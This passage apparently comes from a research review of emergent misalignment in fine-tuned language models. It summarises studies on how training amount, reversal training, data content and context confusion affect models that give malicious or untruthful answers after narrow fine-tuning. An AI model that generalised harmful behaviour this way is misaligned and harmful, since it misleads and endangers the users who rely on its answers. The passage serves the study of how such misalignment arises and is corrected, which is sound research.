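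The amount of training also affects emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the misalignment appears once a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early avoided it and preserved an average of 93% of the performance on that task. With medical fine-tuning data, however, it avoided the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds a more gradual relationship, in which misalignment usually rises as the loss on the narrow data falls.

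Broad misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in the insecure-code model with 35 steps of training on secure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such rapid recovery could depend on superficial properties of the training data. After the researchers equalised these properties without changing the data's meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

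### Generalising widely and generalising as intended

How widely a model generalises and whether it generalises as its developers intend are separate questions. If training on correct health advice stops a model from giving malicious answers about money, the effect is broad and welcome, whereas the effect of training on bad health advice is broad and unwelcome. A model that learns to write insecure code but behaves the same elsewhere has generalised narrowly, though its code is still bad.

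Measures of diversity can't distinguish training data that causes misalignment from data that doesn't. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also made a control version with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the control versions showed almost no increase in misalignment. The prompts in each pair were equally diverse, so the difference came from the content of the answers.

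*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own contexts carried the same behaviour into contexts where it was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about privacy.

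The models had no examples showing where the behaviour should stop, so checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, the CoinRun agent in section 8 had no levels in which the coin was somewhere other than the end. More examples from the original context would add variety without correcting this. The models would probably need examples from both contexts, with different answers in each.
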